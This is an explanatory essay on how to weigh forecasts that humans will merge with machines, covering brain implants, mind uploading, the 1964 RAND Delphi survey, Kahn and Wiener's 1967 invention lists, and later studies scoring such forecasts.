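# Weighing Unlikely Technological Futures: The Prediction That Humans Will Merge with Machines

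## What merging with machines means, and how a forecast of it is stated

Merging with machines means any lasting union of a human mind with computing hardware, such as a brain implant that extends a person's thinking or a mind that runs on a computer and no longer needs a brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical survey of how one might copy a brain into software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) identify a 1929 book by J.D. Bernal as perhaps the earliest source of the idea. Bernal pictured people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts and so living, for practical purposes, forever. The futurist Ray Kurzweil sees putting our thinking into machines as one more way for humans to expand what they are, while the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that someone with too many enhancements may no longer be the same person (Fortune, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, 2026).

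Forecasters mostly give the stronger versions of human-machine merging a low probability within the next few decades, but few give them zero. These probabilities mean very little unless the forecaster specifies the version and the date.

### Four things people predict

The most modest prediction, an implant that restores a lost function, has already come true. Such an implant is a brain-computer interface, which links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, whom an accident in 2016 had left paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive one from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded. The journalist Ashlee Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*. A surgeon removed a circular piece of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, the region that controls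 movement. Arbaugh had been tapping a screen with a stick held in the mouth, but can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

An implant that extends intelligence would be a different achievement, because it would have to give a healthy person more memory, speed or reasoning than their own brain supplies. This is closer to what people in Silicon Valley mean by "the Merge", the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Vance writes that Arbaugh has AI "fused right into his brain", which overstates what the device does, since it is built to send his intended movements to a computer.

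Gradual replacement goes further, because the brain itself disappears piece by piece. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the most discussed version, in which a tiny robot attaches itself to a single neuron, learns how it behaves and what it connects to, and then takes its place. Robots repeat this until no biological neurons remain. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that this method would be the first to succeed. The equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain while also working as part of it, and anyone with such equipment could instead take apart and scan a preserved brain.

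Taking a brain apart is the usual picture of mind uploading. Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's working in enough detail to behave as that brain would, and mind uploading is whole brain emulation of a particular person, meant to carry that person's mind into a computer. Chalmers reports a widely held view that a destructive form of uploading may be the first to become feasible. In one version, technicians freeze the brain, go through it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer model. The original does not survive. (Chalmers counts gradual replacement as a kind of uploading too. For forecasting it helps to keep them apart, since one needs a machine that works inside a living head and the other a scanner for a dead brain.)

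An upload has to do more than imitate a person well. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

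### Licklider's partnership

The American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider made the best-known early prediction of a union between people and computers in 1960. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he hoped that within not too many years human brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly". He meant a person working with a computer at a desk, though out of context the phrase sounds like a description of an implant.

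In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider kept a record of how he spent his own working hours as a technical researcher. About 85 percent of his supposed thinking time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise, but no two experimenters had defined the noise measure in the same way. Putting the numbers into comparable form took several hours of calculation, and the comparison then took a few seconds. Licklider wanted a computer to do such calculations, while the person set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. The two would communicate through a shared display on which both could draw and write, and perhaps through speech. However closely they worked together, the person could still get up and leave, so Licklider's symbiosis falls short of merging in the sense used here.

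Licklider was fairly confident about the order of events but almost entirely uncommitted about how long they would take. He expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain at most things, so the partnership would be temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

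### The assumption behind uploading

Uploading, unlike implants, assumes that a mind depends on the brain's functional organisation and not on its material. Functional organisation is the pattern of how parts affect one another, so circuits that affect one another in the same way as brain cells would do the same job. Chalmers points out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, because wetness depends on the material, but a simulated computer really is a computer, because computing depends only on the organisation. If consciousness depends on the material, as wetness does, an upload would not be conscious.

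Chalmers thinks consciousness is like computing, and argues for this by imagining a gradual replacement of the brain. Suppose that engineers replace your neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. Your behaviour never changes, and you go on saying that you are conscious. Your consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade, or stay throughout. If it vanished suddenly, all of it would depend on a single neuron, or on part of one. If it faded, at some stage you would be seeing in black and white, say, while believing and reporting that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both of these very implausible, which leaves the possibility that consciousness stays even after the last neuron is replaced.

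The argument has two weaknesses. Chalmers assumes, for the sake of argument, that exact functional stand-ins for neurons are possible, which may be false if some of what neurons do cannot be computed. The argument also relies on an intuition that nobody could be so badly wrong about their own experience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, rejects the conclusion, arguing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation is not sufficient for it. *Replication Ethics* (2017) is more agnostic, arguing that we have no firm facts about consciousness that bear on the matter and that we can imagine theories in which the physical material matters as well as the organisation.

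A forecaster can often step around this dispute. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an emulation could behave like a particular person, and even hold down that person's job, without any strong metaphysical assumption being true. The assumption becomes necessary only when one says that the emulation has experiences. So a forecast of whole brain emulation could come true in a world where Seth is right, and a forecast that people will live on as conscious uploads could not. (Whether a conscious upload would be the same person as the original is a further question again.)

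### Four claims that sound like one

"Humans will upload their minds" can express any of four claims, and it is easy to argue for one of them and conclude another:

1. Uploading is possible in principle: no law of nature rules it out.
2. Uploading is buildable: people could make it work with knowledge, materials and computing power within their reach.
3. Someone will have built it by a certain date, say 2060.
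4. Many people will be using it by that same date.

Each claim implies the one above it. Every future in which many people use uploading by 2060 is a future in which someone has built it by 2060. If someone has built it, it was buildable, and whatever is buildable is possible. A claim cannot be more probable than something it implies, so

P(widely used by 2060) ≤ P(built by 2060) ≤ P(buildable) ≤ P(possible in principle).

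To take invented numbers, a person could assign these four claims probabilities of 1, 5, 50 and 90 percent, from left to right, without inconsistency. That person might sound enthusiastic in a philosophy seminar and sceptical in an investors' meeting. Someone who gave 5 percent to "buildable" and 10 percent to "built by 2060" would have made a mistake. The ordering holds only if the last two claims use the same date, because wide use at some point in history may well be more likely than a first working example by 2060.

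A lot of confident talk about uploading overlooks the gap between the first two claims. If the brain's activity is a physical process that a computer can in principle calculate, then some computer could in principle run a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom, who are sympathetic to uploading, say plainly that this does not show that the calculation is feasible.

### Putting a number on it

The percentages above are credences, which are degrees of belief stated as probabilities between 0 and 1, so a credence of 0.05 means 5 percent. An event with a 5 percent chance sometimes happens, so we can't check a single credence against the facts. We can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on each of 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them.

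Most people are bad at judging how unsure they are. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes studies in which people gave a low and a high figure for an unknown quantity, chosen so that they were 98 percent sure the true value lay between them. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2 percent of the time, but in most of the studies it did so about 30 percent of the time. This is a reason to distrust narrow ranges of years for the arrival of any unbuilt technology.

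We can be uncertain about whether a technology will ever be built (the existence question) and about when it will be built, if it is (the timing question). The chance that it arrives by a given date depends on both. You may be 95 percent sure that an overdue parcel will turn up and still think there is only a 10 percent chance that it will come today. If you tell a friend "probably not today", the friend may wrongly conclude that the parcel is probably lost. A low probability of uploading by 2060 can likewise be misread as a claim that uploading will probably never happen.

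The structure of a forecast matters as well. A conjunctive forecast comes true only if several conditions all hold. A disjunctive forecast comes true if any one of several routes succeeds. People misjudge both, in opposite directions, and Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag, putting each marble back after drawing it:

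| Bet | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| Red seven times running, from a bag that is 90 percent red | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 |
| Red once, from a bag that is half red | 0.50 |
| Red at least once in seven draws, from a bag that is 10 percent red | 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52 |

Most people chose the worse bet both times, preferring a 0.48 chance of winning to 0.50, and 0.50 to 0.52. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people start from the chance on a single draw, 90 percent or 10 percent, and adjust too little from it. Uploading is a conjunctive forecast because somebody must scan a brain, turn the scan into a model and run the model. A plan made of plausible steps like these will tend to sound likelier than it is. "Some kind of merging will happen" is disjunctive and will tend to sound less likely than it is. Licklider made a related point in passing when he wrote that the combined probability of the rare events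 human operators have to deal with is "often much too large to neglect".

### What "low but non-negligible" can mean

A reasonable reading of the phrase is a credence of between 1 and 10 percent that a defined thing will happen by a stated date. Even that range is wide, because 1 percent corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 against and 10 percent to odds of 9 to 1. (How small a probability can get and still be worth acting on depends on the stakes, and is a separate matter.)

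A prediction that humans will merge with machines is meaningless without a definition of merging and a date. If merging includes any implant that links a brain to a computer, the probability is 1, because Arbaugh already has such an implant. If it means uploading a person by the end of next year, the probability is very close to zero. Two people who both call merging "unlikely" may give it probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand.

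The probability assigned to uploading within the next few decades should be neither zero nor high. It should not be zero because no known physical law forbids uploading. Also, under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever one learns, so even a working emulation of a mouse could not raise it. A high probability is not justified either, because nobody knows how to build an emulation of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and generally cannot infer what neurons do from a map of how they connect. No one has recorded every electrical pulse from nearly all the neurons in a whole brain at once, even in a worm.

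These considerations rule out the ends of the probability scale but don't settle whether the chance is 2 percent or 8. They do show what a usable forecast would look like. An example is a 3 percent chance that, by the end of 2060, someone will run an emulation of a particular person's brain, and people who knew that person will be unable to tell its answers from the person's own. The resolution criteria, or rules for judging the forecast, would also have to require that the builders worked from a scan of the brain, because otherwise a language model trained on a long enough diary might pass.

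## The 1964 RAND survey: whether a technology will exist and when

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) records that a panel of scientists gave 2020 as the year by which there would be an even chance that people could extend their intelligence by connecting their brains directly to computers. At least a quarter of the panel answered "never", and a single date cannot express both when the technology will exist and whether it will exist at all.

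### How the survey worked

Olaf Helmer worked at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its work for the American military, and Theodore Gordon was a consultant there. They wanted expert opinion about the next ten to fifty years, a period for which they could find almost no tested forecasting techniques. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, receive a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again, without learning who else is taking part. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) explains that the experts are kept apart because, in a conference room, the loudest person may prevail over the one with the soundest argument, and people may be reluctant to drop an opinion they have already stated in front of their peers.

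Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them returned at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the mathematician Richard Hamming. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned only 14 or 15 forms per round on average.

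In the first round, the Science panel listed inventions that its members thought the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the suggestions to 49 items. In the second round, each expert spread the probability of each item over a series of periods, and Gordon and Helmer used these figures to calculate the year by which that expert gave the item a 50 percent chance of having happened. In the third round, they told the panel where it agreed, picked out some of the disputed items, and asked for new dates. They also asked anyone whose date was far from the rest to give reasons. The fourth round was similar, except that the form gave the minority's reasons next to the majority's view. Experts could also answer "never".

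When a panel's 50 percent years are ordered from earliest to latest, the median is the year in the middle, and the lower and upper quartiles are the years a quarter and three quarters of the way along. For the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities, the Science panel's median moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while the upper quartile moved from 2050 to 2000. The experts may have persuaded one another, but the panel's membership had also changed, and Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds, so they would not say what had moved the median.

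### A direct link between brain and computer

Two panels estimated a date for "man-machine symbiosis", in which people would extend their intelligence through a direct electromechanical connection between the brain and a computer. Licklider had used the word "symbiosis" differently four years earlier, for a partnership between a computer and a person at a desk. The table gives the panels' dates, along with two other items that help to interpret them.

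| Item | Panel | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extending intelligence by a direct link between brain and computer | Science | 1990 | 2020 | never |
| The same | Automation | 1985 | 2010 | 2600 |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | Science | 1997 | 2600 | never |
| Mining and making rocket propellant on the Moon | Space | 1980 | 1990 | 2020 |

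On a panel of about 15 people, an upper quartile of "never" means that at least three or four of them could name no year by which the link would be more likely than not. The Automation panel's 2600 is hardly more hopeful. Gordon and Helmer warn that precise dates so far ahead are not very meaningful, and a person who answers 2600 has probably stopped forecasting and is expressing doubt. The same goes for the median on direct recording. (Looking back for RAND, Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, reports that nobody had yet put information directly into a human brain, though Pentagon researchers had done so with mice.)

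Gordon and Helmer write that the Space panel disagreed about "when (but not whether)" propellant would be produced on the Moon. Three quarters of the panel gave a year no later than 2020. But one minority view in the last questionnaire was that production was at least 50 years off, if it ever came, because carrying the machinery to the Moon would cost too much. The quartile range leaves out the latest quarter of the answers, so it can end in a specific year even when a few panelists say "never".

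The appendix reprints the questionnaires, including the reasons that experts gave for unusual dates, but it contains little argument about the link between brain and computer. Gordon and Helmer told the Science panel that its opinions diverged widely, possibly because people had read the question differently. They told the Automation panel that most of its members expected the link "not in this century, if ever", which combines doubt about when the link would exist with doubt about whether it would exist at all.

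Respondents may well have read the question in different ways. An early version for the Automation panel described a symbiosis that used electrical "pick-offs" from the brain, which sounds like a device for reading signals, while the final version required an extension of intelligence. Someone thinking of pick-offs could reasonably give a much earlier date than someone imagining a larger intellect. Whether today's implants satisfy the 1964 wording depends on the same difference.

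The kind of doubt people had is clearer for some of the other items. One objection to drugs that raise intelligence was that they would never work, because drugs cannot affect the basic pattern of connections in the brain. But an expert who expected personality drugs to take at least 50 years, because research on them had barely begun, doubted only the date.

Gordon and Helmer list "the notion of an actual symbiosis of man and machine" among the suggestions that surprised them, but in their sketch of the year 2100 they call it "a distinct possibility".

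### One date, two disagreements

Let p be the chance that anyone ever builds a certain technology, and let F(t) be the chance that it arrives by year t, supposing that it arrives at some time. Then

P(built by t) = p × F(t).

The technology has to arrive at some point, and that point has to be no later than t. As t increases, F(t) approaches 1, so the probability on the left approaches p but never exceeds it.

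A 50 percent year is the year in which p × F(t) reaches one half, which happens when F(t) reaches 0.5/p. Since F(t) can't be more than 1, there is no such year if p is below one half. (If p is exactly one half, the year exists only if there is some date by which the technology is certain to have arrived, assuming it ever does.) So a forecaster who thinks a technology has a 45 percent chance of ever existing has no 50 percent year to give, and would truthfully answer "never" on Gordon and Helmer's form.

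Here are three invented experts who might have sat on the Science panel:

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that it ever arrives (p) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Chance that it arrives by 2000, if ever | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Chance that it arrives by 2020, if ever | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Overall chance by 2000 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Overall chance by 2020 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
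| 50 percent year | 2020 | 2020 | never |

Anna and Ben both answer 2020, but their beliefs differ. Anna is nearly sure that the technology will come and expects to wait for it, while Ben seriously doubts that it will come but thinks it will arrive fairly quickly if it does. Carla gives the technology almost twice the chance that Anna does of arriving by 2000, even though her answer makes her look like the sceptic of the group. Someone making plans for 2000 should therefore be more concerned by Carla's forecast than by Anna's.

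This makes it very hard to recover the Science panel's view of the existence question. At least half of the panel gave a year no later than 2020, so they put p at one half or more. At least a quarter said "never", so they put p at one half or less, if they took the question literally. The panel's average p could have been as low as 0.25 (if half of the members said one half and the others zero) or as high as about 0.88 (if three quarters were certain and the rest said one half). The second-round forms, on which the experts had spread their probabilities over several periods, contained far more of this information, but Gordon and Helmer discarded most of it when they reduced each form to one year.

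The value of p depends on both whether a technology is possible and whether people want it enough. The Science panel gave the breeding of intelligent apes, whales and dolphins for low-grade labour a median of 2020 and an upper quartile of "never", the same as it gave the link between brain and computer. The answer "never" does not distinguish between a technology that is impossible and one that nobody wants enough.

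### When nothing has happened yet

A forecaster who waits for a technology that does not arrive should also lower the probability that it ever will, by an amount that depends on how soon they expected it. Suppose you start with a probability p = 0.6 that the technology will ever arrive, and you think that if it does, there was a 50 percent chance of it arriving by today. In 100 possible histories, the technology never comes in 40, has already come in 30, and comes later in 30. It isn't here yet, so you can rule out the 30 in which it has already come. The technology still arrives in 30 of the remaining 70, so your new p is 30/70, or about 0.43.

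In general, Bayes' rule gives

new p = p × (1 − F) / (1 − p × F),

where F is the chance that the technology would have arrived by now, if it was ever going to. In the example p has fallen below one half, so a forecaster who used to have a 50 percent year no longer has one. Nothing has gone wrong in the laboratory. Time has passed, and that was enough.

Suppose 2020 ends and the technology hasn't arrived. Anna's p falls from 0.95 to about 0.90. Ben's falls from 0.60 to about 0.20, because he had expected the technology to come by then if it was coming at all. Although they gave the same date and saw the same outcome, their estimates of p are now about 0.70 apart. If Gordon and Helmer had asked each of them for p as well as a date, this gap would not be surprising.

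The calculation treats F as fixed, which is often unreasonable. The Science panel's median date for fusion power, for example, was 1986. Suppose someone in 1964 was 95 percent sure that fusion power would come eventually and, if it did, 95 percent sure that it would come by 2020. If it had not come by then, the formula would cut that person's p to about 0.49. But fusion powers the sun, so the better conclusion is surely that the 1964 timetable was too optimistic. A delay is evidence against both the timetable and the technology. How much to revise each depends on why the delay happened, and a forecaster who shifts F to later dates should lower p by less.

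### How far apart the dates lay

Gordon and Helmer noticed that experts disagreed more about distant events than about near ones, in a fairly regular way. When a panel's median date for an event was x years away, the quartiles were on average about x years apart, with the lower quartile about 2x/3 years away and the upper about 5x/3. For an event with a median of 2000, which was 36 years away, this gives quartiles of 1988 and 2024.

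This pattern can serve as a rough test of whether a panel is disagreeing about more than timing:

| Item | Median | Quartiles expected from the pattern | Actual quartiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fusion power | 1986 | 1979 and 2001 | 1980 and 2000 |
| Propellant from the Moon | 1990 | 1981 and 2007 | 1980 and 2020 |
| Brain-computer link (Automation) | 2010 | 1995 and 2041 | 1985 and 2600 |
| Brain-computer link (Science) | 2020 | 2001 and 2057 | 1990 and never |

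The forecasts for fusion fit the pattern almost perfectly, and those for Moon propellant extend a little later than it predicts. The forecasts for a link between brain and computer don't fit at all. Their lower quartiles are about ten years earlier than predicted, which could easily come from people reading the question differently. Their upper quartiles are centuries later or have no date. Doubt about whether the link would ever exist can explain these upper quartiles, but ordinary disagreement about the speed of research can't.

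The quartiles measure how much the experts differed from one another, but experts who agree can still be very unsure. Gordon and Helmer also measured individual uncertainty by asking the Science, Automation and Space panels for the years by which each event would be 50 percent and 90 percent likely. For events with a median date no later than 2000, the 90 percent year was typically about 1.8 times as far away as the 50 percent year. At that ratio, an expert who gave an event even odds of happening within 20 years would give it a 90 percent chance of happening within 36.

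That was quite confident, because if an event is equally likely in every year in which it hasn't yet happened, the 90 percent year is about 3.3 times as far away as the 50 percent year. A narrower estimate can be justified, for instance if engineers are already working through a known list of steps. But Tversky and Kahneman found that people give ranges that are much too narrow, and their finding applies here as well. A 90 percent year also exists only if p is above 0.9, so anyone who named one was making a strong claim that the technology would exist, perhaps without noticing.

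### How the other forecasts fared

Looking back, Gordon lists 13 forecasts he considers on target, including desalination, oral contraceptives, organ transplants, artificial organs and automatic translation. His "big misses" include fusion power, general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, limited control of the weather, and a crewed landing on Mars. He describes the review as cursory, and he is assessing his own study.

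Some of the successful predictions were also easy, because in 1964 American women could already get the contraceptive pill and surgeons had been transplanting kidneys for ten years.

The Science panel's median forecast for automatic translation was 1972. Crude translation programs existed by then, but people couldn't rely on one for everyday use until several decades later. Gordon counts the forecast as a hit because the technology came. In terms of the formula, the panel was right to think p was high but badly wrong about F, at least if it meant translation useful to an ordinary person. A list of hits and misses that ignores dates can't show this kind of error, so the more useful scoring exercises check old forecasts against their deadlines.

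The result for fusion is harder to interpret. The forecast for 1986 failed, but we can't tell whether the panel was wrong that the technology would exist or only about when. We could settle whether it will exist only if someone succeeded or found a reason why nobody could. The same is true of weather control, which the panel had expected by 1990.

The space forecasts were badly wrong. Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' medians to describe a world with a permanent Moon base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. The Space panel agreed closely about the near future, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that its specialists expected space programmes to follow. Because the specialists all relied on this timetable, which depended on continued government funding, their agreement was weak evidence that the forecasts were right.

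Long experience and good data did not guarantee accurate forecasts either. The Population panel predicted about 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were over 6 billion. It predicted around 8 billion in 2100, but Bauman points out that there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

### Criticism of the Delphi method

Gordon and Helmer admit that many of their survey's questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. One panellist complained that people who agreed about all of the technology might still give answers at opposite ends of the range because they understood the question differently. Gordon and Helmer reply that some ambiguity is unavoidable, since exact wording tends to become legalistic and would put respondents off.

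One of their own examples suggests that exactness is worth the trouble. The Automation panel at first considered computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile was "never". Gordon and Helmer changed the item to a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The upper quartile dropped to 2025, and after they explained what they meant by "understand" it dropped again, to 2000. Part of the apparent doubt about existence had come from the wording. (The new item was also a good deal easier to satisfy, so the experts were no longer dating quite the same thing.)

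Other critics doubted the experts' competence. One respondent preferred the opinion of a single expert to that of several "diluted by a multitude of incompetent guessers". The panels covered very wide fields, and Gordon and Helmer accept that nobody could be equally competent in all of them. They suggest that future respondents rate their own competence on each question, though they had not worked out how to compare different people's ratings.

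A related complaint was that medians favour the majority over a lone forecaster who turns out to be right. In principle, the method guards against this by letting people with unusual views give their reasons and try to change the others' minds. Gordon and Helmer concede that in practice they did not press hard enough for those reasons.

A more theoretical objection was that publishing a forecast can change whether it comes true. A confident prediction about an invention might attract money to it, for example. In reply, Gordon and Helmer let f(x) be the true probability of the event once people have heard that its probability is x. If f changes smoothly, there must be some value of x at which f(x) = x, and a forecaster who announces that value will be correct. Suppose that f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x. Announcing 10 percent would produce a true probability of 25 percent, but announcing 40 percent would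 produce 40 percent. The argument shows that an accurate public forecast is possible, but it is less helpful in practice because nobody knows f, and an enthusiast could still choose a number for its effect.

Their general defence is that people will plan for the distant future anyway, and that all of these faults are at least as bad when planners rely on casual guesses. That is a fair reply to someone who would prefer an unrecorded hunch, but it doesn't show that the dates are reliable.

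The harshest criticism came from RAND itself ten years later. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, examined about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that companies and governments stop using the conventional method until someone had established it scientifically. Sackman found considerable evidence that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers, and argued that the apparent consensus was group suggestion, in which people see where the middle of the group is and move towards it. Above all, hardly anyone had checked the forecasts against what happened. However, Sackman had not surveyed all the applications, and suggests rather than claims to prove that most Delphi results are unreliable.

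The evidence on this is mixed. Dalkey, in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that opinions converge from round to round, mostly between the first and the second, and that accuracy also improves where researchers can check the answers, so convergence isn't merely conformity. But that finding comes from questions whose answers could be checked soon, unlike a forecast of 2020 for a link between brain and computer. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes a follow-up with the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study. Their forecasts had turned out to be too optimistic, and many of them had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

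*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* offers a more modest standard, that a forecast is useful if it helps people separate genuine from avoidable uncertainty. The IQ item meets this standard because much of the spread in answers disappeared once the question was clear. The survey does less well on the link between brain and computer because Gordon and Helmer never fully separated vague wording from doubt about whether such a link would exist.

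Still, the disagreement about that item deserves more weight than either median. Experts' answers tend to converge after they see the group's answers. For repeated questions, the final distance between the quartiles was typically about five eighths of the original. Yet at least a quarter of the Science panel still answered "never" after going through the same process. The medians are much less reliable. Gordon says that one panel's results do not predict what another panel would say, and here the two panels' medians were ten years apart.

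## The 1967 list of less likely inventions: what scored forecasts say about base rates

Three years after the RAND survey, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed the inventions they expected by 2000 and graded them by likelihood. The grades let us compare how sure they were with how often they were right. A scored list like theirs gives a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The set of past cases counted is called the reference class.

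### Two ways of connecting a brain

Kahn and Wiener's article in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, lists a hundred areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur" within 33 years. Number 34 is the "practical use of direct electronic communication with and stimulation of the brain". Other items on the list had mixed results. Parents can now choose a child's sex (number 40) by having embryos tested, and the "two-way pocket phones" of number 81 arrived well before 2000. Nobody can hibernate for months (number 35) or order a programmed dream (number 87). Recoverable boosters that make space launches cheaper (number 68) arrived in the 2010s, after the 33 years had passed.

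Kahn and Wiener's book of the same year, *The Year 2000*, adds two lists. One contains 25 "less likely but important possibilities", including increasing human mental capacity by connecting the brain to a computer. The same list includes "true" artificial intelligence, room-temperature superconductors and suspended animation lasting years or centuries, none of which existed by 2000. The other list contains radical ideas such as antigravity and interstellar travel.

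Kahn and Wiener thought it almost certain that electronics would communicate with the brain, but noticeably less likely that this would increase anyone's intelligence. The RAND questionnaires had not clearly separated these two predictions. By 2000 doctors were treating tremor with electrodes that stimulate the brain, and a generous judge might accept this as fulfilling number 34. No implant had extended a healthy person's intelligence by then.

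Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, works out what probabilities the lists imply. Kahn and Wiener called the 25 less likely items "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or a probability between about 17 and 83 percent. Anything from 4 to 21 successes out of 25 would have been roughly consistent with that range. The RAND Science panel gave the brain-computer link even odds by 2020, which fits the lower half of that range.

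For the hundred likelier items, Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible expert could argue for "a great likelihood" of each by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. Muehlhauser thinks this could mean either that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true, or that they thought 90 to 95 of the items each had a good chance, say 65 to 90 percent. He prefers the first reading because the hundred had to be likelier than the items on a second list, whose probabilities went up to 83 percent.

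### How the hundred items fared

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities score the hundred items independently. They used a five-point scale:

1. A remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. A good prediction that has come true.
3. Not yet.
4. Just wrong.
5. "What were they thinking?"

An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred passed. On either of Muehlhauser's readings, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. On the reading that Muehlhauser prefers, they did worse than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure. (Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to square with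 a numbered list of a hundred inventions.)

The averaging rule produces some odd results. If seven judges give an item a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the item fails with an average of 2.125, although seven of the eight agree that it happened. If four judges give it a 1 and four give it a 3, it passes with an average of exactly 2. The futurist Andy Hines regraded the list alone and found that 49 percent of the items had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close, so a grader who counted both groups could have reported 74 percent.

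Albright's most useful finding is the difference between fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 percent in each of the other eight fields. The four best-rated items included the pervasive business use of computers and direct broadcasts from satellites to homes. The four worst included the two items on human hibernation and the one on using nuclear explosives for digging and mining. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication machines had already been getting steadily more capable and cheaper by 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Drawing on the same decade's futurology, the economist John Kay (1998) warns in *The future is not what it used to be* that people have been misled by one extraordinary sector, electronics, into exaggerating how fast everything else changes.

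That warning matters for merging with machines, which needs both computing and a great deal of biology. Someone might expect a success rate of 80 percent from looking at the computing in a brain implant, but less than 50 percent from looking at the surgery.

### Why the success rates disagree

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a larger study to find out how far it could trust long-range forecasts. Analysts at Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts, all made at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents and could determine the outcomes of 435 (Mullins 2018, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*). A forecast counted as successful if the event occurred within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1967 about 2000, that means between about 1990 and 2010.

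About 35 percent of the 435 forecasts succeeded. Among technology forecasts, the rate was 37 percent. In Kahn and Wiener's book, 12 of 32 forecasts succeeded, compared with 11 of 61 in the RAND survey. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time and those based on expert opinion 16 percent, which fits Albright's explanation for computing.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much better result. Its 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 came from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a thriller. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts in their own fields. A forecast earned full marks if, in any technologically developed country, the technology was on sale, was in experimental use, or had passed its tests as a complete system. Partly correct forecasts earned partial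 marks. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for physical ones such as guns and vehicles. Albright found the same gap in a different set of forecasts.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albright | 100 inventions expected by 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | about 45% |
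| Hines | The same 100 | Clearly occurred by 2000, according to one grader | 49% |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on many subjects | Happened close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | Available anywhere by 2020, with partial marks | 0.76 on average |

Much of the difference comes from the definition of success. Under Mullins's rule, an invention that arrives 15 years early counts as a failure, whereas Kott and Perconti would give it a full score. They also asked only whether a technology was available, not whether any army had bought it in quantity. Even then, they could summarize the same judgments in three ways: the average score was 0.76, 81 percent of forecasts were at least half true, and 89 percent pointed to research that was still promising. Many failed predictions about merging with machines would pass that last test, since brain implants are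 a promising field of research.

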